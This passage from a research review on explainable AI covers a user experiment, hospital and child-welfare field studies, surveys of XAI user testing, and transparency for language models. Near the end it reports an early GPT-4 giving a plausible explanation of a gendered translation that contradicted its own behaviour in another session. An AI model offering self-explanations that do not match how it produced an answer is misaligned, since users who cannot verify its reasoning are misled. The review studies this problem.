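In an online experiment, 316 people studied either a feature attribution or a set of curves for two credit card applicants. One group received only the explanation and a short note on what it conveyed. Another could also ask a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full system. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct answer was that the explanation did not contain the information.

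| Correct answers to the six questions | Explanation only | Chatbot that stated limits | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Users of the full system also did better than the first group on the four questions that the explanation could answer, by about 13 percentage points for both kinds of explanation. They had evidently learned to distinguish these questions from the ones it could not answer, since becoming suspicious and answering "cannot tell" to everything would have improved their scores only on the unanswerable ones.

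The two chatbot groups spent more time with the material than the first group, which could explain part of their advantage. The comparison between the chatbots is fairer, because their users spent similar amounts of time and asked similar numbers of questions. Pointing people to a better explanation therefore seems to help them remember the limits of the first one. People who heard only about the limits of a feature attribution also rated it as less detailed than people who saw the same attribution without a chatbot.

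Users of the full system spent 7.4 minutes with it on average and asked 12 questions about two applicants. The experiment required at least five questions about each applicant, so it does not show how many people would ask unprompted. The whole session took 16.2 minutes on average, compared with 10.1 for the group without a chatbot. That much time might be reasonable for someone learning to use a new tool, but few nurses could spend several minutes questioning a single flag.

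Even after this effort, users drew an unsupported conclusion on more than a third of the six questions. They took the test immediately afterward, so the improvement may fade. The test also measured whether users understood an explanation, not whether they made better decisions. Someone who knows what a feature attribution leaves out can still follow a wrong recommendation.

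## Field studies of explanation in hospitals and public agencies

Participants in experiments usually spend a few minutes with an unfamiliar tool, and no patient suffers if they follow bad advice. Clinicians and social workers who use AI in their jobs make decisions with real consequences, but they can also consult other evidence, ask colleagues, and learn over months how a tool behaves. At the few sites where researchers have watched them work, they often relied on these sources more than on any explanation of the model.

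### Discovering explanation needs in a Norwegian clinic

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) follows a development team in Trondheim, Norway, over 18 months. The team's system estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement, from a three-minute video. Early treatment works better, but clinicians can usually diagnose the condition with confidence only at one to two years of age. They have no biological marker to test for and judge largely by watching how a child moves, which one clinician described as a "gut feeling."

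The developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the system. The clinicians could not say, even after seeing mock-ups, because they had little experience with AI and were focused on their patients. Researchers had also tried XAI methods on the model, but the resulting explanations did not satisfy clinicians. The team lacked the resources to build and test several more kinds of explanation, so it decided to show the clinicians a prediction without an explanation and note what they asked.

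Three clinicians tried the system on nine infants. One researcher observed in the clinic for 73 hours. The researchers also interviewed the developers and sat in on ten of their meetings. To limit the effect on the infants' care, the hospital let the team reveal each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment.

The system predicted a 1% risk for the first infant. The clinicians agreed and had no questions. It also predicted 1% for the second, but the clinicians had noticed slightly worrying signs and planned another examination. One of them, whom the paper calls Hanne, asked if she could find out what the model had detected in the video, to check "if we are thinking alike."

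The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement. One had noticed signs of cerebral palsy in a video and two had not. She replayed a ten-second stretch, pointing at the screen, and by the third replay her colleagues agreed with her, although nobody had said exactly what the signs were.

This gave the developers the idea for a graph showing the predicted risk for every five seconds of video. They had it ready for the third infant, whose overall risk was 8%. The graph rose near the end, so Hanne and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist. They explained that this could be a sign of cerebral palsy but was usually a coincidence without other signs. Hanne was satisfied because she could now compare her observations with the model's predictions.

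The first serious disagreement came with the eighth infant. The system predicted a 76% risk of cerebral palsy, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne first thought, "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and scored the infant's movements on a standard assessment, and the score was not very good. The clinicians still found no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

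#### Why the requirements are "evaluative"

Sporsem and colleagues call the clinicians' need an evaluative requirement, which specifies what evidence a system must show and what users must be able to do with it to test their own hypotheses against the system's output. Hanne wanted to judge the evidence herself, much as she would if a colleague disagreed with her, so she wanted to know where to look rather than how the model worked.

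The term comes from Tim Miller's 2023 proposal for "evaluative AI". Miller objected that most XAI systems recommend one answer and then justify it, which encourages people either to accept it without much thought or to reject it outright. He proposed that systems instead present evidence for and against several possibilities. For a suspicious patch of skin, a system might rule out the unlikely conditions and then list the evidence for and against each remaining diagnosis. The Norwegian graph only partly follows this proposal, because the system still gives a single overall risk and does not suggest any other diagnosis.

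The graph also shows when the predicted risk was high, but not which movement raised it. Hanne saw a clenched fist in the last 30 seconds, but the model may have responded to something else during that time. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may come to believe the system reasons as they do and give its output too much weight. When its output differs from their own assessment, they may assume that they made the mistake, as Hanne did at first.

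The case shows that the graph made clinicians look again, but not that it made them more accurate. Only about one in ten infants in the screening program has cerebral palsy, so a group of nine would include about one infant with the condition on average. Two of the paper's authors were also informants in the study, and the hospital and university may profit if the system is sold.

Interviews can work in some cases. The clinicians in Liao and colleagues' hospital case had many questions about a risk model they had not yet used, but the model dealt with illnesses and past hospital visits, which clinicians are used to discussing. The Norwegian clinicians relied on a visual skill that they struggled to describe even to one another, so watching them was probably the only way to learn what would help.

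### Nurses who made sepsis alerts usable

The developers of Sepsis Watch, a tool for the emergency department at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, chose not to explain their model. The tool predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes the two-and-a-half-year project from the developers' point of view and also draws on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation by an independently funded anthropologist.

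The developers gave several reasons for their choice. Experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, so it was unclear what a correct explanation would contain. Hospitals follow a standard treatment protocol whatever the cause. Doctors also rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how the tests work, as long as they know how often the results are right.

The model calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitors the results on an iPad and phones the emergency physician about every patient who scores above 60% or already meets the criteria for sepsis. The physician then decides whether to treat. Only about 20% of the model's high-risk predictions were correct.

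The hospital had reason to put a nurse between the model and the physicians. An earlier system had sent pop-up alerts directly to staff, more than 100 a day for some high-risk patients, and staff canceled 86% of them.

To earn trust without explaining predictions, the developers involved clinicians in choosing the data and the alert threshold. They discussed the model's successes and failures at staff meetings, registered a clinical trial in advance, and talked openly about switching the system off if it did not help. They also wrote the first Model Facts sheet, the drug-style label that Mingels and colleagues later showed to Dutch clinicians. The sheet stated that the model did not explain high scores, and warned against using it in intensive care without further evaluation.

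#### Work that the designers had not planned

The nurses began to open the patient's full medical record before phoning a physician, though the designers had not asked them to. They expected questions and wanted to present the whole clinical picture, which one interviewee called "due diligence." Over time they became skilled at assessing sepsis from records alone.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish later examined this work in more detail with Watkins, and their report, *Repairing Innovation*, describes it as repair. The new tool disrupted established relations in the hospital, since a nurse now had to phone a physician with a warning from a machine. The nurses had to handle differences in rank and think carefully about how to deliver the message. *Disruption and Repair*, a Data & Society talk based on the report, describes how the nurses also drew on what they knew about the team's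 schedules. Elish and Watkins point out that such work is often invisible and undervalued. A hospital that bought the same software without giving nurses time for this work could get little more than another stream of alerts.

Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need to be explainable, but a model's outputs do not. The nurses explained why a physician should examine the patient by finding reasons in the record to suspect sepsis. These were not necessarily the reasons behind the model's score. Such an explanation is appropriate if the physician only has to decide whether to examine the patient, but it would not help a developer find out why the model had raised eight false alarms.

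Most of this evidence comes from people who built the tool and had already decided against explaining it. Staff seemed to give the model too much weight early on and then adjust, but the paper gives no figures for this and was published before the trial had produced results. Duke also had an in-house team that monitored the model and took responsibility for faults. A hospital that buys a model from a distant supplier may need other reasons to trust it.

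*It Takes Two to Make It Right* (Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer, 2025) studies how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect whether physicians follow the prescribed process. An evaluation of only the physician and the model would miss this influence.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

In Thailand, Google tested a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The researchers visited regularly over eight months (Beede, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, 2020).

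The nurses took the photographs and could often tell that an eye was abnormal, but not how severe the disease was. They sent the images to a specialist and typically waited one to two weeks for an answer. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that doctors "don't believe us." Before using the AI system, the nurses hoped it would teach them to read the images better and prove to doctors that their own readings were right.

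In practice, the system often gave no result. Its developers had set it to reject poor images, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist on another day, even if the nurse believed the image showed a healthy eye. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing the photographs. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse recalled screening only ten patients in two hours.

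An explanation of how the model recognizes eye disease would not have solved these problems. A message identifying the dark or blurred part of an image might have prevented some failed attempts, but it would not have improved the lighting or the connection speed. The researchers helped by changing the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images together with the patient's records, and patients had to travel only if a specialist thought it necessary.

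*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which covers 7,651 patients in the Thai screening program between December 2018 and March 2020, reports that the model, when it worked, was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. The system referred 31.5% of the patients, including those with unusable images or poor eyesight, so a clinic's workload depended on more than how well the model recognized disease.

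The Google employees reported the product's problems in detail and changed the procedure because of them, although studying their own company's product could have made them lenient. They also saw benefits, including faster referrals. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

### Radiologists who questioned an opaque tool and radiologists who ignored it

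Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, compared three departments of one large American teaching hospital. Starting in January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours over ten months observing 40 radiologists and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses. Each department used a different AI tool, and none of the tools explained its results. In all three departments, the radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result.

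| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images available | Many thin slices of the chest, viewable from several angles | Eight views, sometimes with ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand |
| What the tool showed | Circles around possible nodules (small growths) | Marks on suspicious areas | An age in years and months |
| Doctors' own uncertainty | High | High | Lower |
| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the area closely and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the area and dismissed the mark | Looked at the X-ray again and kept their first opinion |

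In each department, the tool's results differed from the radiologists' judgments in most of the cases observed. The lung radiologists handled these differences with what Lebovitz and colleagues call interrogation practices. They zoomed in on the marked area, scrolled through neighboring slices, changed the contrast and compared older scans. One radiologist found three marks in places he had considered normal. After checking them, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another delayed her report when the tool stopped working, because it occasionally found something real that she had missed.

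The breast radiologists also knew where their tool had found something suspicious, but they rarely investigated these findings. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. Each radiologist evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day, spending less than three minutes on each, so one extra minute per patient would have added more than an hour and a half to the day. They had also learned that the tool often marked old scars and harmless calcium deposits.

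Bone age helps doctors decide whether to give a child growth hormones. The radiologists compared a child's X-ray with a textbook that had one standard image for each year of age, while the tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months. The radiologists could not tell where the extra precision came from. When they disagreed with the tool, they could only look at the same X-ray and textbook again.

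#### What made the difference

All three tools were similarly opaque, so opacity alone cannot explain why only the lung radiologists regularly used the results. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons: how far the tool reduced the doctors' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine. These are plausible, but the type of disease and the tool also differed in each case. The lung tool may simply have been more useful to its doctors than the breast tool was.

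The study also cannot show which department made the best use of AI. Ignoring a tool that constantly marks scars may be sensible. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back because of an area that the tool had not marked. A colleague later judged the area harmless, so the patient might have avoided the extra visit if the first doctor had trusted the tool. But without long-term follow-up, nobody could say for certain who was right.

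The fieldwork is now several years old. Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* describes AI that matches or exceeds human radiologists' performance. Ignoring the output of such a tool does more harm than it did in 2019. Questioning the output can also do harm if it leads a radiologist to reject a correct result, so the practices that worked in the lung department would need testing again.

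### Child-welfare workers and a risk score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A screener takes a call, gathers information from public records and runs the tool, which uses hundreds of pieces of administrative data to produce a score from 1 to 20. The screener then makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides whether to investigate. A supervisor who wants to dismiss a report that scored 18 or higher must go through an override process.

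For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) visited the office twice within two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions.

After half a decade of use, the score was still a source of tension for many workers. They relied on it more or less depending on four things:

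- what they knew about a family that the model did not
- how they thought the tool's abilities compared with their own
- the pressure they felt from the organization to follow it
- whether they thought it was predicting the right thing

Allegheny County's child welfare screening model estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). A screener has to decide whether the present report justifies an investigation. These questions are related, but a family could need help now without being likely to lose a child later. Listing the records that raised the score would not remove this mismatch, though knowing exactly what the score means would help staff.

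Such a list could also help workers decide how much to discount a score. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022), a companion study of the same office, one worker said that a person's imprisonment ten years ago "has nothing to do with what’s going on today." A worker who holds this view may want to discount a high score that rests on old records. To do that accurately, she has to know whether the old records raised the score and by how much, and she can't work that out from the score alone, which is a number from 1 to 20.

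GroupLens reports that, with workers' corrections, decisions had smaller racial disparities than the tool's scores alone would have produced. Kawakami and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of the office's data, which found signs that staff as a whole could compensate for wrong scores. But *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior screeners consistently recommended more reports for investigation, so a family's chance of being investigated may depend partly on which screener takes the call.

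Other accounts of the tool are more favorable. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection* presents it as an example of successful human-centered design and partly credits the agency's leadership. This doesn't necessarily contradict the fieldwork, because a tool can improve decisions overall while frustrating its users, and two weeks of visits can show why workers resent a score but not how it affects children. The county's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* likewise distinguishes between the perceived and actual effects of such models.

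The organization using a tool may also shape decisions more than any feature of the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of a child-welfare agency, argues that systemic problems determine how workers make decisions, and that researchers need to spend time in such agencies to understand their pressures and shortages, which laboratory experiments leave out.

### How people managed without an explanation of the model

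#### Checking their own evidence

At most of these sites, people checked the AI's output against evidence they could interpret themselves. This was easiest when the output pointed to something specific, such as five seconds of video or a spot on a scan. When it was a single number, such as a bone age or a risk score, they had no obvious place to start. Even a specific location was not enough for the breast radiologists when they had no time to look at it.

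A person's check on a model is also weaker when both use the same evidence. The Duke nurses consulted the electronic records that supplied the model's data, so a wrongly recorded temperature could cause errors by both. The Norwegian clinicians had examined each infant in person and watched the video, which gave them a better chance of catching a mistake.

#### Asking colleagues

People also turned to one another, as the Norwegian clinicians did when they replayed a video together. At Duke, every alert led to a conversation between a nurse and a physician. But colleagues were more helpful in understanding the patient than in understanding the tool. When two bone-age radiologists discussed whether their tool considered the wrist bones, neither knew. A record of colleagues' decisions, as in the social transparency designs, could not have answered that question unless one of those colleagues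 knew how the tool worked.

#### Learning where the tool goes wrong

The breast radiologists learned over several years which marks they could usually ignore, and the Duke staff took the model less seriously after the first period of use. How well people learn a tool's mistakes depends on whether they find out if it was right. A Duke nurse heard from the physician during the same phone call whether the patient needed treatment for sepsis. A breast radiologist who dismissed a mark might never find out whether the patient later developed cancer, so she could grow more confident each year that the tool was wrong without good evidence.

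This kind of learning can therefore produce bad habits as well as appropriate reliance. Checking for particular errors, as the radiologists in Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong's study did, is safer than dismissing a whole class of results, because the radiologist still looks at the image.

#### Working around the tool

Some workarounds improved the system, such as the nurses' habit of opening the record before a call, but others hid faults. A nurse who edits a photograph until the software accepts it may get the patient a result that day, but the developers' statistics would count the image as usable and show no sign of the problem. The edited image may also be no more reliable than the original. Researchers found out about such practices by observing the work in person.

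Organizations do not always account for the time that workarounds take. Lebovitz and colleagues found that radiologists using AI spent longer even on simple cases, because they had to make sense of a second opinion they had not requested. AI suppliers often promise that their products will save time, and managers who expect faster work may pressure staff to skip the checks that make an unexplained output safe to use.

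### Did anyone miss the explanation?

Findings differ by site on whether clinicians need explanations. At Duke, the developers reported that their tool was used successfully without them. In Trondheim, an XAI specialist on the team was surprised that clinicians did not demand details of how the model worked. But radiologists in all three American departments repeatedly asked what their tools based their results on, and complained that they could not find out.

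The difference may be partly due to how often people and the AI disagreed. The Norwegian clinicians largely agreed with the system on most of the nine infants, and when its prediction matched theirs on the first one, they asked no questions. The American radiologists disagreed with the AI in most cases. Liao and colleagues' interviews with designers had already suggested that "why" questions usually follow a surprising output. Few questions in a trial with few disagreements are therefore weak evidence that users do not need explanations.

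The bone-age department is the clearest example of a missing explanation. One radiologist said that she and her colleagues might disagree with the tool if it relied on the wrist bones, which some of them considered less informative than the fingers. A map of the areas of the X-ray that most influenced the tool's estimate could have shown them whether it did. Such maps were technically available for this tool, but the hospital had not installed them. Lebovitz and colleagues therefore recommend developing more interpretable tools, but they caution that explanations allow professionals to engage with AI without ensuring that they will.

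Users may also benefit from an explanation they have not asked for. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that doctors should be able to understand how a model reaches its recommendations, because examining its reasoning can lead them to revise their judgment and improve their practice. The Norwegian graph could draw a clinician's attention to a movement she had overlooked, but she could learn a new sign of cerebral palsy from it only if she worked out for herself which movement mattered.

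A single site can disprove a general claim. The lung radiologists regularly used a tool that gave no reasons, so professionals don't only use AI they understand. The Thai clinics show that an accurate model can still cause patients needless trouble. Neither case shows how common the pattern is, particularly as hospitals and agencies that let researchers in may be unusually well run or unusually interested in AI. People may also behave more carefully when watched.

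It is harder to show from such cases that an explanation would have made no difference, because none of these studies compared similar groups of staff using the same tool with and without one. The Trondheim team came closest by adding the graph partway through, but only two infants came before the change. The bone-age department could have run a fairer test by showing the maps for a randomly chosen half of its X-rays. Researchers could then have compared how often radiologists changed their minds with and without the maps, and asked specialists who hadn't seen the tool's answer to judge whether the changes were improvements.

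## Reviews of how often explanations are tested on people

Most XAI papers do not report testing their explanations on people. Systematic reviews, in which researchers search databases for all papers that meet fixed criteria and record the same facts about each one, have found that from under 1% to 22% of XAI papers report such tests. The figure depends mainly on which papers the reviewers included and what they counted as a test.

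### From 0.7% to 22%

The lowest figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers and preprints with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". They reviewed those 253 by hand and excluded 16 that did not present an explainable AI method. For each of the remaining 237, they recorded whether its authors had run any experiment with people to test the method.

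In all, 128 papers scored 1, or 54% of the 237 and 0.7% of the 18,254. Papers scored 0 if their authors only compared explanations with labels that people had written earlier, or said the method was explainable by design and needed no test. A score of 1 means that the authors ran a test, whether or not the explanation passed. The criterion comes from Tim Miller and two colleagues, who found no such test in 23 papers from a 2017 workshop.

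The true share of papers that test explanations on people is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. Suh and colleagues counted the other 18,001 papers as untested without checking them. Their search phrases did not include "user study" or "participants", so they could have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned "a user study with 40 nurses". *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) found 206 user studies of AI explanations published by July 2022. If all 206 were among the 18,254 papers, the share would be at least 1.1%. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten tests, the share would be only 7%.

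Reviews of a narrower set of papers give higher figures. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that 22% included a user study and a third offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that look convincing. In the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a user study, although 76% demonstrated or discussed a concrete practical effect of explainability.

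| Review | Papers in the count | What counted as a test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with XAI terms | Any experiment with people, if the title or abstract pointed to one | 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues | 237 whose title or abstract pointed to human testing | Any experiment with people | 54% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method | Any user study | 22% |
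| Nauta and colleagues | The same 312 | A user study with experts in the field | about 5% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three conferences | Any user study | 11% |

A stricter criterion would lower every figure. Of the 128 papers that passed Suh and colleagues' test, 13 did not say how many people took part, and excluding them would reduce the share from 0.7% to 0.6%. Some of the others only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, and some compared its explanations with obviously worse ones, such as explanations with grammatical errors. Excluding these too would lower the share further, but Suh and colleagues do not say how many there were.

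The two reviews covered different conferences and kinds of paper, so the fall from 22% to 11% does not show that testing has declined. The 11% is also less certain. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, then checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22. With 20 different questions, probably only one or two of those 25 answers were about user studies.

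For machine-learning conferences, one in ten to one in five is still a better estimate than 0.7% of the share of papers that test explanations on people. Neither review covered the specialist HCI conferences, where user studies are more common.

#### Does every paper need a test on people?

Suh and colleagues compare explanations to drugs, which companies cannot sell without clinical trials. They also describe an explanation as a signal that explains something only if the recipient receives and understands it.

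This argument applies to papers that claim to help people understand a model. It applies less to papers that use XAI to make a scientific discovery, since specialists can check the discovery itself. Participants also can't tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because they don't see how the model works. More than half of the papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' review reported a test of faithfulness, and such tests usually need no participants. Nauta and colleagues cite a warning that user studies run too early in the design process can lead researchers to abandon good ideas. The share of papers that should test explanations on people is therefore well below 100%, though nobody has worked out what it should be.

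People who use XAI methods at work also seldom test explanations on users. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and only four had run a user study. Eight had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were. Even so, 26 said the explanations had helped significantly or moderately.

### What user studies measure

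When researchers do involve people, they often ask for opinions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI: A Survey of User Studies for Model Explanations* by Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) covers 97 papers from HCI and machine-learning conferences over about five years. Its list of what each paper measured gives these totals, with some papers in more than one row:

| Measure | Papers (of 97) |
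|---|---|
| Trust, from questionnaires or from how often people followed the AI | 31 |
| Whether people felt they understood the model | 22 |
| Whether people could show that they understood it, for example by predicting its output | 25 |
| How well people performed a task with the AI's help | 20 |

Forty-four papers measured trust or perceived understanding, more than twice as many as measured performance. Only nine measured both perceived and actual understanding, which often differ, as they did with the empty explanations in the nutrition-app experiment.

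Across the 97 papers, Rong and colleagues found that explanations generally improved perceived understanding, but results for actual understanding and trust were mixed. A researcher who measures only perceived understanding is therefore more likely to report a success.

Designers cannot tell from this kind of tally whether a particular explanation will work. It counts an experiment with 12 students in each group the same as one with 1,250 participants, and it combines studies of movie recommendations with studies of loan decisions. An untested explanation may also work well.

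#### Tasks that fit an experiment

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) surveys research up to May 2022, when Ma wrote it, and describes the typical experiment. Researchers usually took a public dataset, built a trial interface and recruited people online to choose between two answers, such as whether or not a defendant would reoffend. They most often studied users' understanding, and most researchers measured trust by asking users about it.

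A choice between two answers is easy to score, but it omits much of the real work, since a nurse can do more with a flag than accept or reject it. Ma adds that earlier steps in a real task can change how people see an explanation, and that online workers may be poor substitutes for professionals. Results that are accurate for an experiment's participants could still fail to hold in a hospital ward.

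#### Interactive systems

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles, published up to early 2024, on systems such as search engines, recommenders and medical tools. The articles reported 121 user studies with between 3 and 680 participants. The average was 95, and two-thirds of the studies had fewer than 100. Only one of the 46 purely quantitative experiments took place in the field, and it lasted four days. Of the 85 articles that described their interface, about half used a fixed explanation that people could not adjust or question.

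Zhang and colleagues counted 126 measurements of explanations. In 113 of them (90%), researchers relied mainly on what participants reported, such as whether an explanation was useful, satisfying or easy to understand. In the other 13, they recorded behavior, such as how often people opened an explanation or how long they looked at it. But people may look at an explanation for a long time either because it interests them or because it confuses them.

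Zhang and colleagues focused on measures of the explanation itself more than on its effects on decisions, so these figures do not show how often researchers measured task performance. Trust appears only four times because they counted trust in the explanation but not trust in the whole system.

Fourteen of the measurements concerned an explanation's accuracy or fidelity. Participants without access to the model can usually judge only whether an explanation is plausible, so a high rating from them would be weak evidence that it is faithful.

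*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites earlier reviews that found that studies rely heavily on ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence, which make it hard to compare methods across studies. One of those reviews adds that laypeople's satisfaction may be a poor measure of an explanation's quality.

### Who the participants were

Peters and Carman asked whether researchers consider cultural differences. Nearly half of their 206 user studies (99) did not report which country or region the participants came from. The other 107 break down as follows:

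| Participants | Studies | Studies with conclusions that went beyond the people studied |
|---|---|---|
| Only from Western countries | 87 | 63 |
| Only from non-Western countries | 9 | 5 |
| From both | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 107 | 75 |

"Western" here refers to countries that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which have about 12% of the world's population. The United States appeared in 53 of the studies, and 82 of the 107 named only one country or region. Researchers with more varied participants were not significantly more likely to draw broad conclusions, although one would expect them to be if researchers had matched their claims to their evidence.

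Peters and Carman counted a conclusion as broad if its wording applied to people in general, for example "users prefer" instead of "our participants preferred". One such sentence was enough, even if the rest of the paper was more carefully worded. A criterion more lenient to the papers would have given a lower figure than 75 of 107 (70%), and some of the sentences may reflect writing habits more than considered claims. A broad claim can also be justified if there is good reason to think that culture makes no difference. But 193 of the 206 papers did not mention that culture might make a difference.

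#### Could culture change what people need?

In psychological experiments, people in the United States tended to explain behavior by a person's beliefs or character, while people in India, South Korea, China and Saudi Arabia more often cited social roles, rules or circumstances. For example, an observer might say that a nurse helped a patient because she is kind, or because caring for patients is her job.

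Most XAI methods explain a model by describing what happens inside it. Peters and Carman found such explanations in 183 of the 206 studies they reviewed. Only seven studies tested explanations that referred to things like social rules or context, and none compared how people respond to the two kinds.

The psychological findings may not carry over to AI. Someone who explains a nurse's behavior by her role may still want to know which laboratory result raised a risk score. People in the same country also differ widely, and Peters and Carman warn against treating their categories as fixed descriptions of a culture. They searched only for papers in English, so they may have missed relevant research from China and elsewhere. Their review shows that researchers have neglected the question, but it does not show that people in different cultures need different explanations.

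Neglecting where participants come from is a particular problem for a movement that asks "explainable to whom?" If a paper describes its participants only as "users", a designer in Kenya or Indonesia cannot tell whether its results apply to the people who will use the system. Testing in one country is legitimate, and often all a team can afford, but the paper needs to name the country and limit its claims accordingly.

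Peters and Carman also examined 34 reviews of XAI user studies and found that 28 did not mention that culture might affect what people need from an explanation. Mueller and colleagues' 2019 review was one of only two that named a relevant cultural difference. Only one review warned against overgeneralizing, and its authors overgeneralized elsewhere in the paper. A designer who relies on a review's summary may never learn that the evidence came mainly from Americans.

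### Whether human-centered papers meet their own standard

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers in the human-centered movement test their ideas on people. The surveys of user studies can't provide the figure because they included only papers with participants, but they show how well researchers who involve people follow the movement's other advice.

Ma found in 2022 that most researchers started from a research question, such as whether one type of explanation produces more trust than another, and built an interface to answer it. Few first found out what users needed, then designed an explanation and tested it. Some of the projects described in earlier sections do follow this order, including the Norwegian work on cerebral palsy.

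Researchers also often leave out basic details about their participants. In Zhang and colleagues' review, only 34 of the 121 studies reported how much participants knew about AI, and 61 did not report participants' ages. This makes it hard to build on results such as the difference the robot experiment found between AI students and other people.

Researchers have tested the organizational half of Ehsan and Riedl's argument even less. Ma found that almost all of the experiments involved one person working with one AI system, usually on a single decision or a series of similar ones. Such experiments cannot show how a colleague's opinion or the fear of blame affects how people use an explanation.

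Awareness of the problem has not been enough to change what researchers do. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues reviewed, 11 cited the 2017 paper in which Miller and colleagues called for more attention to human behavior, and five of those 11 did not test their explanations on people. Field tests are scarce partly because they are slow and expensive. Reporting participants' country and knowledge of AI takes very little effort, so there is less excuse for leaving it out.

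## Studies of explanation and transparency for language models and agents

Most experiments in those reviews used a model that sorts or scores one kind of case, such as a loan application. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, and people use the same model to write poems, plan trips and summarize contracts. A feature attribution can explain a risk score in a few lines, but a three-page answer contains hundreds of choices that a reader might ask about.

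Companies that train language models often keep the training data and weights secret. Other companies adapt these models and build them into products, so even a product's maker may know little about the model inside it. The models' answers are fluent even when they are wrong, so readers cannot rely on clumsy wording to alert them to errors. Anyone can ask a model why it gave an answer and get a plausible explanation, but the explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer.

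### A roadmap from 2023

Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, review four established approaches to transparency and ask how they would have to change for language models. They judge transparency by whether it helps people reach their goals. Someone generating a poem for fun may need hardly any, while a company choosing a model for its search engine needs a great deal.

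| Approach | Information it provides | Difficulty with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Model reporting | What a model is for, how its developers trained it and where it does badly | Nobody can list all the uses of one model, and other companies adapt it further |
| Published evaluations | Results on tests | Results for the model alone may not hold for a product built on it |
| Explanations | How the model works or why it produced an output | Many methods need access that providers refuse, or cannot handle such large models |
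| Communicating uncertainty | How far to rely on an output | The probability of a wording differs from the probability that the answer is true |

Providers often published a few example prompts and responses instead of a full report. These examples can mislead buyers if the provider picks only the good ones. Evaluations, by contrast, gave too much information. One collection contained more than 200 language tasks from more than 400 researchers, and a product team would struggle to work out which results mattered for its users.

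Liao and Vaughan reproduce a test of the explanations given by an early version of GPT-4. The model translated "teacher" into Portuguese with the masculine noun and gave the reason that the masculine was the default. In another session, it had listed "teacher" among the professions whose default form was feminine. A user who saw only one of the sessions would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

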